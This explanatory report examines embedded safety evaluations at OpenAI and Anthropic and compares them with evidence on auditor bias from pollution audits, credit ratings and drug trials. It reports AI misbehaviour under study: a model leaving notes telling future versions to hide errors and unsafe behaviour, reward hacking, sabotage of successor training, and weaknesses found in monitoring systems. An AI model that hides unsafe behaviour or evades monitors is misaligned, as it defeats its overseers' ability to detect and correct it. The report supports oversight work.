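Researchers can't learn from an open-weight model whether Anthropic or OpenAI rewarded deception in a particular training run, or whether staff at either company ignored an alarm. Often they can't answer such questions even about the open model itself from its weights. Trišović and Sivaloganathan cite audits which found that many supposedly open releases lack training data or documentation.

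A grant-funded team can still use open models to prepare for this kind of investigation. It can run its own reinforcement learning, plant a few tasks that reward false reports of success, and build software that finds them among millions of attempts. If a developer later gives the team six days with its real records, the team can spend those six days looking for deception instead of writing the search tool.

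## Projects carried out inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In an *embedded project*, outside researchers work within a developer, using its internal systems, for an agreed period and scope. OpenAI hosted two such projects in the summer of 2026, and in the autumn both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to take in more evaluators. Most of the projects whose length is known last weeks or months. At least two of the evaluators, METR and Transluce, take no fee, so a lack of money at OpenAI doesn't explain why their visits there are so limited.

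### Three weeks at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The broadcaster CNA reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

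METR took no fee, as usual, and CNA's account mentions no payment to Redwood. The visit lasted 16 working days, four fewer than the AEF-1 standard recommends for many evaluations.

The two researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended.

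There was a good reason to keep the full report private, because a detailed account of gaps in a monitoring system would help people evade it. But OpenAI could also redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they had done so in some earlier evaluations. Disclosing that a passage was removed would help an attacker very little, and it would help readers judge how far to trust the rest. The two nonprofits said they expected more transparency in future.

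In their other project at OpenAI that summer, the researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident. The work was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

The three investigators had far too much material to read in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, as quoted in Mother Jones. With more time on site, the investigators could have checked more of those results themselves.

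OpenAI redacted non-public information from that report too. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

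### What the evaluators wanted

After Amodei and Altman promised employee-like access in September, several research groups published ideas for how it should work.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm while only company staff are using it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor.

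A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and publish what they find. Evaluators can look for counterexamples to the claim that a particular training run never rewarded deception, whereas "our training is safe" is too vague to check. Publishing the results lets readers see which claims survived. However, evaluators may never examine a problem that no claim covers, so it matters a great deal who writes the list of claims. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

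GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues at several research organisations, goes further by recommending continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They should cover how the developer monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions it applies to them, and whether its models are aligned.

METR published its own proposal on 14 October. METR wants to test the safeguards around internal agents, analyse a developer's past incidents, and measure how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. For experiments, it said evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

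### The argument over publication

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In mid-October, Reuters reported that both companies had nonetheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

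The companies feared losing trade secrets, either through a published report or through an evaluator who later worked with a rival. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators, and banning evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to whole organisations, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has since agreed to do. Even if it applied only to individuals, an evaluation organisation would need a separate team for each company, which is expensive for one with a few dozen staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols, which probably address the same worry.

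Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while the two sides got to know each other.

OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. That policy is reasonable, but METR and Redwood did not have the right to make this disclosure in the July pilot.

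Ordinary contracts already contain some of these restrictions. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI developer's consent. Such a clause causes little trouble in most industries, but in AI safety the confidential information may be the finding itself. For example, how a developer rewards a model during training is a valuable secret and also the main evidence on whether training encouraged deception. An evaluator who can't describe it may have to ask readers to accept the conclusion on trust.

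The evaluators had little bargaining power because no law required the companies to admit them and the White House accord did not specify how evaluations should work. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the public benefit corporation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access and know that "it comes at a cost".

### Faculty and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. It announced the choice before the two companies had agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. The planned work includes evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic pays for the work, but Reuters' accounts of the deal don't include the number of evaluators or Faculty's fee.

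Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Faculty can meet the equity condition, but the company it evaluates pays for the work, and Faculty's owner, Accenture, also helps large companies adopt Anthropic's products. Accenture is big enough to survive a dispute with one AI company, but a critical report could still cost it business. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Faculty would be easier to trust if it published its contract terms.

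On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR's six staff employee-like access, and described a system with three tiers, as Reuters reported:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact passages, and evaluators can challenge the redactions in public.
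- In the third, evaluators have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second. METR is the only one so far.

SecureBio is in the first tier even though it had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, so experience doesn't guarantee good terms. It still needs permission to publish its current review. Anthropic says it will consider more access and stronger publication rights after this review, which gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic happy while writing it, even if Anthropic never asks for changes.

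METR's terms are much stronger. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

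METR has no access to the architecture of Anthropic's models or to customer data, which limits what it can assess. For example, a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make the model harder to monitor. METR could perhaps infer this from the model's behaviour, but could not confirm it from the design. METR also has to rely on Anthropic's account of what happens when customers use the models.

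Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work quite well, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave.

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Some of this work may predate the October arrangement, since METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build still more powerful AI by itself. Some people in the field responded by calling for regulation. Anthropic does not pay METR and cannot veto its findings, and the publication of an assessment that caused difficulties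 for AI companies is some evidence that the publication rights are real.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo on 16 November. It calls all four organizations "embedded assessors", but the terms of their agreements differ so much that the name gives little idea of what each one can do.

**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run, recordings of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors, broader than the July pilot, but not on its scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the first assessment is narrower than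 the survey METR had proposed. METR takes no fee for this work either.

**Transluce**, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so the holidays will probably take up some of it. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and temporary office space.

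Transluce can use a few models, at least one of which OpenAI has not released, and read their full reasoning. It can also review selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

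If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full, unredacted findings. Transluce controls the text of the public report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it discovered that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but failed on a stronger internal one, it could report the failure to the committee but not publicly.

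Researchers at **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will use its software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help OpenAI correct it. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some as the work proceeds. The newsletter writer thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right whether or not OpenAI pays for it. The accounts of the agreement don't include a fee or an end date.

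This kind of work may well improve OpenAI's models more than an audit would, because the people who can fix a problem hear about it immediately. But it is a poor way to find out whether OpenAI can be trusted, because a team that helps repair a training run is in effect checking its own work when it reports that the run is safe. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information cited by thezvi, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI still has an unusual interest in staying on good terms with it.

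### Apollo's terms

Apollo's agreement is the most ambitious of the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years, to study whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports a worrying example from OpenAI's own research, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

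The source of the money is less clear. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) describes Apollo as an outside organisation that OpenAI contracted, but mentions no fee. Apollo has sold evaluations to frontier developers before, so payment is plausible. How much Apollo has to lose from a dispute would depend partly on whether OpenAI pays nothing, the cost of the work or more.

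Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and a second on the other three. Each will set out the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

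Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo gets relevant code and data, as well as results of reinforcement learning runs with rewards and any available reasoning. It can also question intermediate checkpoints. The agreement limits access to particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information might look bad.

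Under a similar rule for publication, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo can therefore still publish a damaging conclusion, though perhaps without the evidence that would persuade a sceptic. The rule is also hard to enforce from outside, because most damaging evidence about a training run is also confidential. OpenAI could have a sincere commercial objection to a passage and also want it removed because it is unfavourable.

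The limits on conversations are tighter. OpenAI selects the employees who can discuss confidential matters with Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. Formal conversations must go on record. If another employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to NPR.

Apollo also can't publish information based on what employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. For example, an engineer might say that a manager overruled a colleague who wanted to stop a training run. If Apollo has access to a written record of the decision, it can use that. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

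OpenAI has a fair case for a rule of this kind, because employees misremember things and speak loosely, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. But evaluators interview people largely to learn what the documents leave out, such as who felt under pressure or which warnings people ignored. An employee who knows such things has to tell them to an evaluator who must involve the employer first. The private interviews METR requested would deal with this problem, and Apollo could still check what it heard before publishing.

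### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Most of the outside researchers who commented thought OpenAI had not given the assessors the kind of access an employee has. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee who couldn't use Slack and could discuss work only with approved colleagues would struggle to do the job.

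OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can seek a formal statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the access was deep and included some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. This may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint, because researchers can have very deep access to one training run and still know much less about the company than an ordinary employee does.

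Some of the criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed and who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was some form of improper information sharing during a safety collaboration with outsiders. All three said that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to, and saw it as a retreat from Altman's commitment.

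One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni had just lost his job and had reason to be harsh about his former employer, but his account of the negotiations fits what Reuters had heard from other sources in October, and the published terms support the complaint about access.

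Whether or not the dismissals were justified, which thezvi leaves open, they may make the agreements less effective. An OpenAI employee deciding how much to tell Apollo now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over what they shared with outsiders. Such an employee has good reason to say as little as possible, even in a conversation that OpenAI has approved.

The dispute became public again in early December, this time between OpenAI and Apollo, one of its assessors. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company planned to give at first. He said he was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while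 the two sides were still talking. According to Infobae, Chen said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's biggest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is only one part of one model's training. Neither man publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable the company has been. The two stages of Apollo's work also matter, because Chen was defending the initial access.

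Examining a single run could disprove Apollo's first claim, that training did not reward subversion, but could not confirm it for other runs. Suppose a company's models had gone through ten comparable training stages, two of which rewarded deception. An evaluator who examined one stage at random would have an 80% chance of missing the problem. OpenAI did not choose at random, and its largest run is a sensible place to start because it probably affects the model's behaviour a great deal. But METR's first assessment also covers OpenAI's largest run, so two of the four teams may be studying the same run while nobody outside the company examines the others.

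Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo has the right to publish that, with its reasons. Such a report would embarrass OpenAI, which gives the company some incentive to widen Apollo's access before the report is written.

### What remains unexamined

| Project | Length | Outside staff | Who pays | Access and scope | Publication |
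|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August | One from each | METR takes no fee; no fee reported for Redwood | Code, documents and some staff, to test the monitoring system | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and evaluators could not independently disclose this |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Five-year plan | Not reported | Anthropic | Evaluations and adversarial testing; details unsettled in October | Unsettled in October; Anthropic reserves approval for new firms |
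| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Six | METR takes no fee | Employee-like, to assess risks, incidents and practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Six | Fee not reported | Selected models, records and staff, to test four claims | Two reports; redactions, but not merely for unfavourable findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | METR takes no fee | One large training run; monitor assessment still under discussion | Findings public, with confidential information redacted |
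| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Not reported | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Controls its report; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Fee not reported | Training runs and model internals, mainly to help OpenAI | Some findings, as the work proceeds |

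None of the four projects at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out, and this is their biggest omission. Apollo may come across evidence about this when it looks at internal use, but its task is to find out whether models misbehaved. An evaluator could confirm that a monitor raised an alarm but not be allowed to investigate why a manager ignored it. METR's remit at Anthropic, by contrast, includes the company's practices.

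The review of past incidents is another gap. METR had asked to analyse a developer's internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face incident as its example. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that this incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four assessors may see records of some of these incidents if they involve an agreed model and fall within an agreed period, but none is assigned to review all 80 to find out what they have in common.

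OpenAI's assessors also don't have a project on the security controls and permissions of its internal agents, one of the three areas GovAI recommends covering. These controls limit what a model can do if it tries to subvert its developer. If Apollo found a model willing to do so, readers would still need to know what the model could have accessed.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after it announced the four agreements, so none of these assessments could affect the decision to release it. Four months is enough to study a training run thoroughly, but by the time Apollo publishes its second report, OpenAI may well be training a model that the report doesn't cover. Evaluators who stayed could repeat the same tests on each new model and see whether a problem was getting worse. This is the main reason to prefer GovAI's continuous assessments to a series of pilots. OpenAI and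 Transluce intend to follow their six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions, but they have not settled the details.

Short visits also make it hard to check whether fixes work. METR and Redwood left OpenAI in August without verifying its fixes to the monitoring system, which the company had expanded while they were still testing it. The second monitor assessment could show whether the fixes work, if OpenAI and METR agree on its scope.

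## Whether the payer changes the findings: evidence from audits, credit ratings and medicine

Anthropic pays Faculty for its evaluations but doesn't pay METR. Many readers will trust METR more for that reason, but whether they should depends on how much a payer can change what a reviewer reports. The best evidence comes from pollution audits, credit ratings and drug trials, because researchers in those fields could compare reports with independent measurements or with reports that someone else paid for.

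### Why leniency pays

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator for six months at a time, and the evaluator has a 90% chance of winning each new contract if it writes mild reports and an 80% chance if it writes harsh ones. If the chance of renewal is r, the expected number of further contracts is r ÷ (1 − r), which is nine for a mild evaluator and four for a harsh one. At $450,000 per contract, the harsh evaluator can expect $2.25 million less in future work. An evaluator that charges only what the work costs still faces this pressure because, although it loses no profit when the client leaves, it has to find the money for its researchers' salaries.

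An evaluator can make a report milder without lying, and without the developer asking, by describing an ambiguous result as inconclusive or putting a worrying one in an appendix.

Clients can also get mild reports from evaluators who never soften their findings, by hiring those whose honest opinions suit them. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. A company funds researchers who already lean its way and doesn't interfere with their work. The money helps them publish and win promotion, so their views gain influence without anyone changing their mind.

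### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the strongest test of these incentives, a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Before the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

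That system already had some sensible safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants and auditors told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price was around 24,000 rupees, about 60% of the roughly 40,000 that an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

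In 2009, the economists and the regulator randomly chose about half of 473 plants to follow new rules for two years. The economists assigned each of these plants an auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the choice. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool that the economists had raised, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

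In the second year, pay also depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, so the economists could measure how much auditors misreported under each system. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

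| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee per audit | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants, though some auditors still understated pollution.

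In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had. The difference within firms was at least as large as the difference across all auditors, so the result isn't explained by better auditors signing up for the new system.

The plants responded by polluting less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because wastewater was cleaner. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports a 28% fall. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

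This pattern matches how the regulator used its powers, since honest audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 50% above the limit.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once and there were too few plants to test them separately. Some of the changes would probably have failed on their own. If a central pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, auditors known for leniency would still have attracted clients. With random assignment but no re-checks, a plant could have bribed its auditor. With higher fees but no re-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

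Two comparisons give some indication of what individual parts of the Gujarat package did. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised those audits might be checked too. But neither comparison was randomised, and the experiment did not estimate the effect of changing the payer alone. METR is unpaid but still depends on invitations, so its position includes only one part of the package.

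The economists tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. They measured the effects over only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they were checking.

### Credit ratings after the issuer began to pay

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began to charge the companies that issue the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

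In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. They subtracted Moody's rating of each bond from S&P's and compared the average difference before and after the switch. An economic change that affected both agencies' ratings equally would cancel out.

S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but the gap disappeared after S&P began charging issuers. According to Jiang and colleagues, S&P's ratings rose by an average of 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. This lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. The rise occurred only among bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which is what a conflict of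 interest would produce.

However, generous ratings can still be accurate, because a company that pays an agency may also show it private information, and some companies are safer than they look from outside. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and finds that the agencies' more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits. Agencies that charged issuers also became better at predicting default than those that charged investors.

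Both results could be right, since a rating can be slightly too favorable and still better informed than the one it replaced. Better information is the strongest argument for letting a developer pay its evaluators, if payment persuades it to open its records. But METR's access at Anthropic shows that a developer can share private information without paying.

Long relationships give clearer cause for concern. In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The advantage was greater for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for long-standing clients' bonds than the ratings alone would justify.

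Research summarised by the journal Review of Finance found that credit rating agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of investment earned them the most. In 2005, they earned 2.5 times as much from rating structured finance, such as bundles of mortgages, as from rating corporate bonds, but by 2009 corporate bonds brought in more.

### Drug trials and what reaches print

Companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

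In a Cochrane review, industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the industry-sponsored studies would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their own results less often. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to settle whether sponsorship affected those findings.

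The industry studies were as good as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better at *blinding* (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). A reader who checked only the methods would therefore have missed whatever made the results more favourable.

These averages don't prove that sponsorship changes results, because a company may spend its money on better drugs or test them against weaker ones. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this problem by comparing trials of the same combinations of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

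Across all the drugs, a product appeared 49% more effective when its maker had sponsored the trial. Differences in dose, trial length and patients did not explain the gap. Most of it arose because companies were more likely to publish the trials in which their own drug did well. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the gap shrank considerably.

It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to publish only trials that had been registered in advance. Registration makes it harder to hide a disappointing trial, because other people know it took place. Other practices in medicine were changing at the same time, so registration may not fully explain the difference.

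*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* finds that 92% of the trials funded entirely by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those funded jointly by industry and others. The difference isn't necessarily bias, because companies may prefer to fund a trial alone when they expect the drug to succeed.

### What carries over to AI safety

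Auditors in Gujarat knew which number would keep a client out of trouble, but AI evaluators rarely have such a number. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that audits are hard to compare because developers view risks differently and nobody has standardised the measures. An AI evaluator therefore has less reason to adjust a score to meet a threshold, but more room to be lenient in describing what the score means. A second team can repeat a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests more easily than it can re-check a judgment that the model is unlikely to sabotage its developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes clarity among its eight principles for designing audits. Leniency would be easier to spot if evaluators clearly stated what would have changed their verdict.

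AI evaluators also build their reputations partly by finding problems. A team that catches a model deceiving its users gets attention from donors and potential recruits, while the main result for a Gujarat auditor who reported heavy pollution was a lost customer. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few large auditors, but note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not produced reliable reports without oversight.

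A reputation for finding problems can also bias an evaluator. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study in which ratings leaned towards the positions of the investors who paid for them, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Replacing a developer's money with a donor's may likewise change the pressure on an evaluator without removing it, since an evaluator whose donors already believe that AI is dangerous might be too quick to publish an alarming result.

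Perhaps the most important difference is that developers often want to know about problems with their models. A plant manager already has a fair idea of what the plant emits and gains little from an accurate audit. But a developer may not know that its model has lost a safeguard. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra let OpenAI repair one before release. A developer therefore has a good reason to hire strict evaluators, as long as it controls who else reads their findings.

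The medical evidence is especially relevant because a drug company, like an AI developer, needs to know whether its product works, and most of the bias that Oostrom found came from deciding which completed trials to publish. If AI evaluation follows the same pattern, the engineers will hear about serious problems while the public gets a milder account, and the contract's terms on publication may matter more than the fee.

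In other ways, AI evaluators are more exposed to pressure from clients than the auditors in Gujarat were. An audit team there could take on up to 15 plants a year, so it might lose a fifteenth of its work if one client left. An evaluator with three frontier developers as equal clients would lose a third. A plant that submitted no audit also risked closure, whereas a developer can usually decline to invite any evaluator. Evaluators have some bargaining power because few organisations can do the work, but a developer that drops one mainly loses credibility.

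Unpaid reviewers can also face this pressure. Worry about future invitations affected METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, even though the work was unpaid. None of the studies of audits, ratings or drugs isolates cases where the reviewer depends on the company for access but not for income.

Under some new and proposed laws, AI developers would nevertheless typically choose and pay their own verifiers, roughly as plants did with auditors under Gujarat's old rules. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers. Connecticut has already passed a law creating a pilot with up to five such organisations. Licensing may keep out incompetent firms, but it may not prevent biased findings, since Gujarat's auditors were licensed too.

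### Which safeguards the evidence supports

The reform with the strongest support is to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, because the other reforms are much weaker while a client can shop around. Assigning evaluators at random every year would work badly for AI, since few teams have the skills and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets where auditors face this problem. An outside body could instead appoint a qualified evaluator for two or three years, and the developer could not dismiss it during that time. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotating evaluators after a set period. That may prevent the closeness Mählmann found in long relationships, but Gujarat's three-year limit did little good while plants still chose the next auditor.

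The evidence for changing who pays is weaker, because no study separates the effect of who pays from the other effects of payment. According to J-PAL, Gujarat has used software since 2015 to assign auditors to plants at random, and the plants pay a fixed charge. This seems a reasonable compromise, although the experiment paid auditors with outside money and did not test fixed charges to the plants.

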